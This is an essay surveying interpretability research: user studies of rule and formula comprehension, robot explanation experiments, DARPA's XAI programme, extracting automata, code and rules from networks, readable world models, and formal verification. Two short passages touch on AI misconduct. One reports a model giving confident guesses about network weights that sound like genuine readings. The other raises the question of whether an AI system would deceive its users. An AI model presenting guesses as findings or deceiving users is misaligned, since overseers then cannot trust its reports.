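In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues asked inexperienced participants to answer questions about credit scoring using decision tables, trees or rules. A decision table is a grid that lists combinations of conditions and the answer for each. Participants were more accurate with tables than with the other formats, and preferred them. All three formats can express the same decisions, so a model's layout, as well as its content, can affect how well people understand it.

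Rule lists did poorly in a 2016 comparison by Himabindu Lakkaraju and others, according to *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Participants described a model's decisions faster and more accurately with a decision set, which is an unordered collection of rules, than with a rule list. This is probably because a reader can understand each rule in a decision set separately, whereas a rule in a list depends on those above it.

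Shorter models are not always easier to understand. Lage and colleagues cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes more interpretable. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016) warns that learning methods usually measure comprehensibility by size alone, which can produce models too simple to be accurate or comprehensible.

### What slows readers down

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments to find out which kinds of complexity matter most. They wrote decision sets by hand and told participants that a machine had learned them by studying aliens. The rules recommended food in three experiments and medicines in the other three. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens, so they had to rely on the rules.

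Each participant answered three kinds of question. They chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked one that the system had made, or decided whether a change in the alien's circumstances would make a recommendation right or wrong. The researchers varied the rules and measured how long correct answers took:

| Change to the rules | Extra time, food | Extra time, medicines |
|---|---|---|
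| One more line | 1.0 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each line's answer | 1.6 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | 5.9 seconds | 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds |

New concepts slowed readers most. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about nine. The effect of repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. (The paper's text and its table disagree about whether the effect of length was statistically significant for food or for medicines.)

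Participants took longer when the rules used named concepts. If several rules apply when the weather is "windy or rainy", for example, the designer can repeat those words in every rule, or define "rough weather" once and use that term afterwards. Participants took about 8 seconds longer with named concepts in the food experiment and 13 seconds longer in the medicine experiment, even though the names made individual rules shorter.

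This result is a concern for systems such as DreamCoder, which shortens its programs by defining new functions. However, Lage and colleagues also cite an experiment on inductive logic programming in which intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster if people recognised them. A concept such as "parent" may save effort because people already know it, whereas they would have to learn an unfamiliar one.

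None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules may have made people slower rather than less accurate. They also excluded more than half of the 900 people they recruited, mostly for failing practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already use such rules, and the general public might make more mistakes.

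How well participants did depended as much on the kind of question as on the rules. In the experiments on length, they took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a change in circumstances than to choose a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. Someone who can apply a set of rules to one case may still find it hard to work out what would have changed the answer.

### Catching a model's mistakes

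One argument for readable models is that people can see when a model goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants, using linear regression instead of rules. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half saw the model's formula, and the rest saw only its predictions.

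With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price. For these apartments, all participants received the same advice, and only the presentation of the model differed.

In the first experiment, participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at simulation. The published test statistics imply a large advantage over the other groups, about 0.9 standard deviations. They were also more confident in the model than participants who saw the eight-feature black box, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

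But they did not follow the model's predictions more closely. On ordinary apartments, the average gap between a participant's final estimate and the model's price was about the same in both groups. Participants would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's price.

The third experiment measured the influence of the advice more directly. Participants estimated each price before they knew about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its prediction. The measure was

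weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, the weight is 0.5. Again, the weight did not differ significantly between the two-feature formula and the eight-feature black box.

To test error detection, the researchers used a weakness in the model. Each bathroom added $350,000 to the predicted price, regardless of the number of bedrooms. They invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's price was far too high. A careful reader of the formula could have seen why, but participants who saw it generally corrected the price less than those who did not:

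| Experiment | Set-up | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | New York prices | Corrected less, by about 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | Prices scaled down to US levels | Corrected less, by about 0.3 |
| 3 | Participants made their own estimates first | No significant difference |
| 4, without a warning | No simulation task | Corrected less, by about 0.4 |
| 4, with a warning | A message pointed out the unusual rooms | No significant difference |

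Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula gave people so much to take in that they missed the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment supports this, because the disadvantage largely disappeared when a message drew attention to the rooms. The third experiment is also consistent with it, since making an estimate first gives people a reason to look closely at the apartment. Overload may also explain why, in the first two experiments, people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst at simulation and at pricing ordinary apartments.

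Readable models may still help people find errors. The researchers used the formula to work out which apartments the model would misprice, and they note that this would have been much harder with a black box. They had plenty of time to look for faults in the model as a whole, whereas the participants were pricing one apartment after another. The participants were also members of the public, and specialists or users of rule lists might behave differently. But specialists make mistakes too. Kasenberg and colleagues misread a simple-looking rule in their own system's programs.

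Hamid, Dodge and colleagues studied how 69 participants predicted an AI's behaviour. They warn that the usual ways of scoring such predictions can produce misleading results. A right-or-wrong score, for instance, gives no credit for a near miss. They used a different measure, called "Loss in Value", to find out which participants the explanations helped, and when. An average score can hide the fact that an explanation helps some users and not others.

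### A robot that explains itself with a grammar

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) ran the most direct test of a grammar as an explanation. Their robot learned to open medicine bottles, some of which had safety caps that a person must push or pinch while twisting. A camera cannot show how hard a hand is pressing, so people demonstrated the task wearing a glove with 26 force sensors. The researchers recorded 64 demonstrations on three bottles.

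The robot learned two models from these recordings. The first, an And-Or graph of actions such as grasping, pushing, twisting and pulling, was built from fragments much as in Tu and colleagues' method. The second was a neural network that used the forces on the robot's gripper to predict what a human demonstrator would do next.

A parser combined the two models to choose each action. *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small grammar. After the robot grasps the cap, the grammar gives pushing a probability of 0.6 and pinching 0.4. When the parser adds the evidence from touch, pinching scores 0.119 and pushing 0.060, so the robot pinches.

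The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times, including two bottles that were not in the demonstrations. It did significantly better with the grammar and the touch model together than with either one alone. Overall, the two models were about equally successful, but the touch model did better on the bottle with the pinch-and-twist cap. On the new bottles, the grammar did about as well as on similar familiar ones, while the touch model did much worse.

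The researchers then tested the explanations on 150 students, in five groups. Everyone watched the same two videos of the robot, one in which it opened a bottle and one in which it failed. Four groups also saw an explanation:

- the grammar's plan, updated as the robot moved;
- a picture of the gripper, coloured to show the forces on it;
- both of these displays;
- a short text at the end that summarised why the robot had succeeded or failed.

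Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted or believed that the robot could open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new video without explanation and predicted each of the robot's next actions from eight options. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

| Explanation | Average trust rating | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Grammar | 81.9 | 64.1% |
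| Touch | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Grammar and touch | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The grammar raised trust by about 10 points (about 0.6 standard deviations) and correct predictions by 16 percentage points (about 0.8 standard deviations). Adding the touch display made almost no further difference, and touch alone had no significant effect on either measure, although the touch model did help the robot open bottles.

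The text summary improved predictions by 11 points but left trust slightly lower than in the group without an explanation, so trust and understanding need separate measures. Edmonds and colleagues nevertheless call prediction accuracy a "quantitative" measure of trust, reasoning that people trust a machine more if they can predict it. But a person who correctly predicts that a robot will twist a cap without pushing it has good reason not to trust that robot to open a safety cap.

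The evidence for better prediction is also stronger than the evidence for greater trust. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons on each measure, which increases the risk of a chance finding. With a strict correction, the grammar's effect on predictions would still be significant, with or without the touch display, but its effect on trust would not, nor would the text's effect on predictions.

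The study also did not test whether the extra trust was deserved. All the groups saw the same success and failure, so they had the same direct evidence of the robot's ability. People who saw the grammar may have judged that ability more accurately, or the display may just have made the robot look competent. Edmonds and colleagues suggest that the live display probably gave viewers a sense that the robot was making rational decisions.

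The grammar and the text differed in more than format. The grammar appeared during each action and showed every step, while the text came afterwards and was less detailed. The researchers had also written the text themselves. A running commentary in words might have worked as well as the grammar.

Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, found that an explanation affected people's trust in a robot at first, but the difference disappeared after they had watched the robot several times. The changes in trust appeared when participants had to divide their attention between the robot and another task, but not in their survey answers. A rating after two videos, as in the bottle study, could therefore miss both how trust develops and how people act on it.

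### What DARPA's programme found

In DARPA's explainable AI programme, 11 teams developed both new models and ways to present them to users, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Grammars were the only structured learners from the 2016 call that clearly had a place in the teams' projects. Gunning and Aha don't include rule lists or Bayesian program learning among the models under development, and most of the teams worked with deep networks.

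The University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), led the team that used And-Or graphs, and the same group of researchers did the robot study. The team's system represented scenes, events and causes as parse graphs, but it used features from deep networks to connect those graphs to images and video. It could explain a decision by showing how the parts of its interpretation fitted together, predicting what would happen if it acted differently, or stating why it preferred one action to another.

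The UCLA team wanted users to have what it called "justified trust", which DARPA's slides on the programme define as knowing when a system works and when it does not. *CX-ToM* (2021) describes how the team tried to measure this using three parse graphs: the machine's interpretation of an image, the machine's estimate of the user's interpretation, and the user's idea of how the machine interpreted the image. The machine chooses explanations that should reduce the differences among the three.

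The system estimates the third graph from the user's predictions and compares it with the first. Suppose the machine recognised a person from an arm and a torso, but the user thinks it recognised a face. The graphs then differ, so the score is low, however much the user likes the system. The score measures something closer to understanding, though the team calls it trust. An earlier version, *X-ToM*, was better than the alternatives at gaining users' trust in this sense.

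DARPA's framework had separate measures for whether users were satisfied with an explanation, could predict the system, did their task better, and knew when to rely on it. The planned experiments compared users who received full, partial or no explanations, and also included a standard system that could not produce explanations.

By the time DARPA's programme ended in 2021, about 12,700 people had taken part in its studies of explanations. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the other 10,800 took part on their own, many of them online. DARPA had planned to test all the systems on common problems, but decided it would learn more from a variety of tasks. As a result, the programme did not rank the methods or directly compare And-Or graphs with explanations of deep networks.

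The psychology team did not reach all its goals either. Its descriptions of how explanation works helped the other teams design their studies, but a computational model of explanation proved too difficult to build. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, found that users trusted a system more if it could take their advice as well as explain itself. Being able to correct a system may be a good reason to trust it, but it does not mean the user understands how it works.

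The programme's managers concluded that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. A doctor would explain a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a medical review board, and AI systems could not yet adapt their explanations in this way. The apartment experiments suggest that users of a readable model also need different kinds of help. An auditor with time to study the formula can find the flaw in how it values bathrooms, while a buyer looking at one apartment may benefit more from a warning that its rooms are unusual.

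## Whether today's large AI systems could be made readable

The rules and formulas in those experiments fitted on a page, and people still had trouble with them. Today's leading AI systems are deep networks with billions of weights. Researchers could try to translate a finished network into rules, a graph or a program, or try to build an equally capable system in readable form from the start. Nearly all the experimental evidence is about translation.

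The fidelity of a translation is how closely it matches the network. Perfect fidelity is always possible in principle, but it is hard to find a translation that is both faithful and short. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that any language model that reads a limited amount of text is equivalent to a finite-state machine, a system that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each symbol. The machine has one state for every text the model could have in view. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, reads up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so its machine would need about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ states.

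### Graphs and trees for image networks

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Object Parts from CNNs via Active Question-Answering*, built And-Or graphs on top of a trained image network. Each graph describes one part of an object, such as an animal's head, in four levels. *Mining Interpretable AOG Representations from Convolutional Networks via Active Question Answering* (2018) describes these levels. The part is an Or-node that selects the best of several templates. Each template is an And-node whose children are patterns for regions in or around the part. The patterns connect to units inside the network, which form the lowest level.

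The program looks for objects that its graph does not yet explain, asks a person about them and adds what it learns. It located parts at least as well as a standard detector while using a sixth to a third as many hand-marked parts. However, the graph's accuracy in finding an animal's head does not establish that the network uses the head to decide what the animal is.

A later method measures agreement with the network more directly. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, first trained networks so that each filter in the last convolutional layer tended to respond to a single body part. People then named the parts. For each picture, the program approximates the network's score as a sum:

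score ≈ g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + ... + b

Here x₁ is the strength of the first filter's response, g₁ is how much that response counts for this picture, and b is a constant. The tree starts with one leaf for each training picture of the animal. The program then merges pictures with similar values of g into "decision modes", such as one for standing birds, where the head matters most, and one for flying birds, where the wings do.

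These are the averages for the network VGG-16 on 30 kinds of animal. The network itself could tell pictures of the animal from other pictures 96.7 per cent of the time. An overlap of 1 means the tree gives every filter the same contribution as the network does.

| Level of the tree | Decision modes | Correct answers | Overlap with the network's contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 4.8 | 94.4% | 0.23 |
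| Tenth | 69.1 | 88.7% | 0.36 |
| Hundredth | 402.1 | 88.7% | 0.65 |
| Leaves | One per training picture | 87.8% | 1.00 |

A tree with about five modes is short enough to read and nearly as accurate as the network, but it is mostly wrong about which filters mattered. The explanation is better with 400 modes, but few people would read it. Accuracy falls at deeper levels of the tree because the method looks for patterns only in pictures of the animal. A user who checked only the first two columns of results would choose the small tree and get a poor explanation.

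### Automata and code from small networks

A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal state, so a finite-state machine is a natural translation of it. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav use L*, a 1987 algorithm, to recover such machines in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017).

Suppose a network has learned to accept strings that contain an even number of 1s. L* tests whether the network accepts particular strings, such as 11 or 101, and records the results in a table. The strings soon fall into two kinds, so L* builds a machine with two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Reading a 1 switches the state and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. The next step is to check whether this machine agrees with the network on all strings. If it does not, L* needs a counterexample, which it uses to add states.

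Running the network on a single string answers the question about that string. But nobody can run it on infinitely many strings, so the question about all strings is generally intractable. According to *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), Weiss and colleagues instead divide the network's possible internal states into regions and compare the proposed machine with this simplified version of the network. This is a good way to find counterexamples, but it cannot guarantee that none remain.

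Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, go one step further and turn small recurrent networks into Python code. Their program searches for the smallest network that can learn a task perfectly, simplifies its weights, and looks for regular patterns in its internal states. For a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, which turned out to be the digit to write down and the digit to carry. The program then searched for the shortest formulas that update these bits, and found the method children learn at school:

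```
digit = 1 if an odd number of (carry, s, t) are 1
next carry = 1 if at least two of (carry, s, t) are 1
```

Here s and t are the next digits of the two numbers.

Exact code can still be hard to read. Without its simplification step, the program produced correct code for adding the last five numbers in a list, but the variables had starting values such as 198 and 483, and updates such as "−b + c + 190". When the step was included, the code was also correct and just stored the last five numbers and added them.

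The method produced perfectly accurate code for 32 of 62 tasks. It failed on some because the states were too noisy, and on others, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, because the network used a continuous quantity instead of separate states. All the networks were tiny, with at most 81 numbers in their internal state, and Michaud and colleagues had already excluded tasks that the networks could not learn perfectly.

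### What 95 per cent agreement can miss

Suppose a network decides when a car should brake. In a test set of 1,000 images, 50 show a person in the road, and the network brakes only for those 50. The rule "never brake" is very easy to read and agrees with the network on 95 per cent of the images, but it matches none of the network's decisions to brake. Reporting agreement separately for each answer would expose this problem.

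Complete agreement on a sample may not be enough either. If the network does something strange on one input in 10,000, a random test of 1,000 inputs has only about a 10 per cent chance of including such a case. A translation could therefore score 100 per cent and still leave out the strange behaviour. Finding it takes a deliberate search for inputs on which the network and the translation disagree, like the search for counterexamples in L*.

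Small errors also add up in long outputs. If a translation predicts each of a language model's words correctly 95 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, it will reproduce a 20-word sentence only 36 per cent of the time.

### Translating parts of language models

Today's language models are transformers. In each layer, components called attention heads determine how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes the current one.

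*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into a programming language whose operations mirror the network's own. With one simplifying assumption about how the network rescales its numbers, the translation is exact, but its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. The method therefore deletes everything it can without changing too many answers. For a four-layer network that had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, this cut the exact translation from 16,201,616 lines to three. Those lines count how often each character occurs and give the most frequent one the highest score.

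Huang and colleagues call a program faithful if it gives the same response as the network on at least 90 per cent of inputs. Every position in the output has to match, so this is stricter than 90 per cent agreement per word. They found faithful programs for 17 of the 22 tasks on which a network could handle longer inputs than it had seen in training, but for none of the other six tasks. They attribute this to networks that fail on longer inputs having learned a tangle of shortcuts, for which no short program exists.

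They doubt that a whole language model could shrink in this way, because the text it learns from is so varied, though parts of one might. One program they extracted, which copies strings, finds the last place the current symbol appeared and outputs the symbol that came next. Other researchers have found attention heads that do this in real language models.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, looked for rules that describe features in the smallest version of GPT-2, where a feature is a pattern in an attention head's output. A typical rule makes "English" more likely after "speaks" if a Canadian city appears earlier in the text. About 100 such rules were enough to describe most of the features they examined, though the fit was worse in later layers.

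They also found absence rules, which have the opposite effect. For example, "Montreal" might make "English" less likely. Researchers usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it strongly. A word that suppresses the feature rarely appears in those texts, so they can easily miss it. The test of the rules also used only the 100 texts that activated each feature most strongly and 100 that did not activate it at all, which leaves out the doubtful cases in between.

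The largest network in these translation studies is Llama-3B, which has about 3 billion weights. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, showed another language model examples of where each head directs its attention, and asked it to write Python programs that would produce the same pattern. They scored each program with

overlap = Σ min(a, â) / Σ max(a, â)

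where a is the head's attention to a token, â is the program's, and the sums run over all pairs of tokens. If a head gives two tokens 80 and 20 per cent of its attention and the program gives them 60 and 40 per cent, the overlap is (0.6 + 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.4), or 0.67. The best programs had an average overlap of 0.69 for GPT-2 and 0.79 for Llama-3B.

Hayes and colleagues also replaced the models' original attention patterns with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16 per cent on average, meaning the models became somewhat worse at predicting text. But the team replaced the easiest heads first, and many of these mostly attend to the first token and contribute little. In the 1.1-billion-weight model TinyLlama, deleting the heads did no more damage than replacing them until about a quarter were gone. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, replacing heads always did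 less damage than deleting them, which is stronger evidence that the programs captured something useful.

Even a perfect program would explain only which tokens an attention head attends to. The model's weights would still determine what information the head passes on and how the rest of the model uses it. None of these studies turned a whole language model into readable code, and the leading models are far larger than Llama-3B.

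### Reading behaviour, or asking an AI to read the weights

Other researchers model a system's behavior instead of translating its weights. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) builds small finite-state machines from records of the steps AI agents take, and uses them to predict an agent's next step and whether the agent will fail. This is a form of what DARPA called model induction, and it can work for a model of any size because it needs only the records. Such a machine might show that an agent often submits code without testing it, but it would not show why.

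A language model can also read a network's weights and describe them in words. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small networks as plain text, repeating an earlier study of GPT-6 Astra. Claude recognised all ten untrained networks as untrained. It also edited a controller that had never completed its task, and the edited controller succeeded every time. In all 15 attempts with three text models, it found the attention head that copies repeated patterns.

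But when Kundu asked which language those three models had learned, Claude answered "English" all 15 times, although one had learned Python and another Japanese in Roman letters. Kundu concludes that Claude can read structures it recognises, such as copying heads and textbook controllers, and otherwise makes likely guesses. These guesses can sound as convincing as its real readings, so a person needs tests like Kundu's to tell them apart. Claude is also a deep network itself, and much larger than the ones it describes.

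### Building a readable world model

Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, proposes in *Research Agenda* (2025) to avoid translation by building a world model in symbols. The plan is to find a process that turns a large, varied body of data into a program that captures how the world works. Ruthenis expects reading this program to be hard but within human abilities, like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook at the same time.

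People understand complicated things in layers. They think of a body in terms of organs and an organ in terms of cells, and each step is simple enough to hold in mind. From this, Ruthenis infers that the world itself is layered. Layers also make a description shorter, because a fact about all cells needs to appear only once, so a process that compresses its data as much as possible should end up using them. If the description has to be written in a language such as Python, the process should also favor definitions that build on simpler ones. A neural network would be a long definition, since every weight has to be included.

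This applies rule-list learners' preference for short descriptions to the whole world. One objection is that symbolic learners have already failed at much smaller problems. Ruthenis replies that they failed because symbolic structures are hard to search, and that only the result has to be symbolic, so a neural network could do the searching. Program search guided by language models already works this way on small problems.

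A short description may not be a layered one, however. The shortest description of the world might be the basic laws of physics and a starting state, with no mention of cells or companies. Human understanding is also a weaker precedent than it seems, because people can ride a bicycle or recognise a face without being able to say how. Ruthenis allows for some of this, and would accept a model that people understand as well as they understand their own ideas.

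There is no working system to settle these questions. In 2025, Ruthenis hoped to solve the problem in three to five years, but had only preliminary ideas for one of its three main parts, dividing raw data into useful examples. A program-induction researcher commented that the plan would need a revolution in that field. Ruthenis answered that a new approach can make an old problem much easier, as the car did for people who wanted to travel faster than a horse. That is a fair reason to try, but it doesn't show whether such an approach exists here.

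### Would it be too large to read?

The blogger 1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that changing the form of the model would not help much. A language model has to predict text about anything that exists or that people can imagine, so it must represent an enormous amount of knowledge. Any other kind of model that predicted text equally well would need that knowledge too, and would also be very hard to understand at first. 1a3orn adds that matrices are easier to study than the other designs known to produce general intelligence. In a brain, for example, cells fire at different times and even the strength of a connection is hard to measure.

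Ruthenis's best reply is that a large model could still be readable. A reader could choose one part, follow its definitions back to familiar terms, and ignore the rest, as people do with an encyclopedia. The model could also be smaller if its data covered only one subject, such as biology. 1a3orn's best reply is that people can already study networks in pieces. Researchers have found units that respond to recognisable concepts, and have edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

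The translation experiments count against the strongest version of 1a3orn's claim, that the difficulty has almost nothing to do with the form. The exact translation of a network that finds the most frequent character ran to 16 million lines, even though the task can be solved in three. 1a3orn's argument looks stronger for predicting all human text, because nobody has found a comparable solution for that task.

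Compression may not make a model easier to read, either. It shortens a description by defining new concepts, and unfamiliar concepts slowed people most in Lage and colleagues' experiments. Reading a model in pieces also cannot answer every question. A reader can learn how a model represents the liver from the part about the liver, but whether a system would ever deceive its users may depend on interactions among many parts.

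### Checking without reading

A computer can check some texts that are too long for people to read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (*Understanding AI*, November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step. Reading it would take about 16 years at ten seconds a line and eight hours a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day after its release, following several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

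A shorter version soon followed. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports successful computer checks of a 76,000-line proof, which would take less than a month to read at the same speed. Both proofs passed, but a mathematician who wants to know why the hypothesis is true has a much better chance of finding out from the shorter one.

Even people who never read the proof have to read the statement at the top to make sure it really is the Riemann hypothesis. They also have to trust the checking software. This still saves a lot of reading in mathematics, where the statement and its definitions are far shorter than the proof.

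Some researchers hope for a similar arrangement with AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and others, proposes combining a model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces evidence, ideally a proof, that an AI system meets the specification. The AI itself could then remain unreadable. People would still have to judge the specification and the world model, which again raises the question of whether anyone can read a world model. If the model leaves out a drug's side effect, a system can be proven to meet the specification and still harm patients.

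In one very small case, Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the code from their addition network adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof applies to the code, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the code in place of the network. The proof was possible because addition has an exact definition, and nobody has an equally exact definition of good medical advice.
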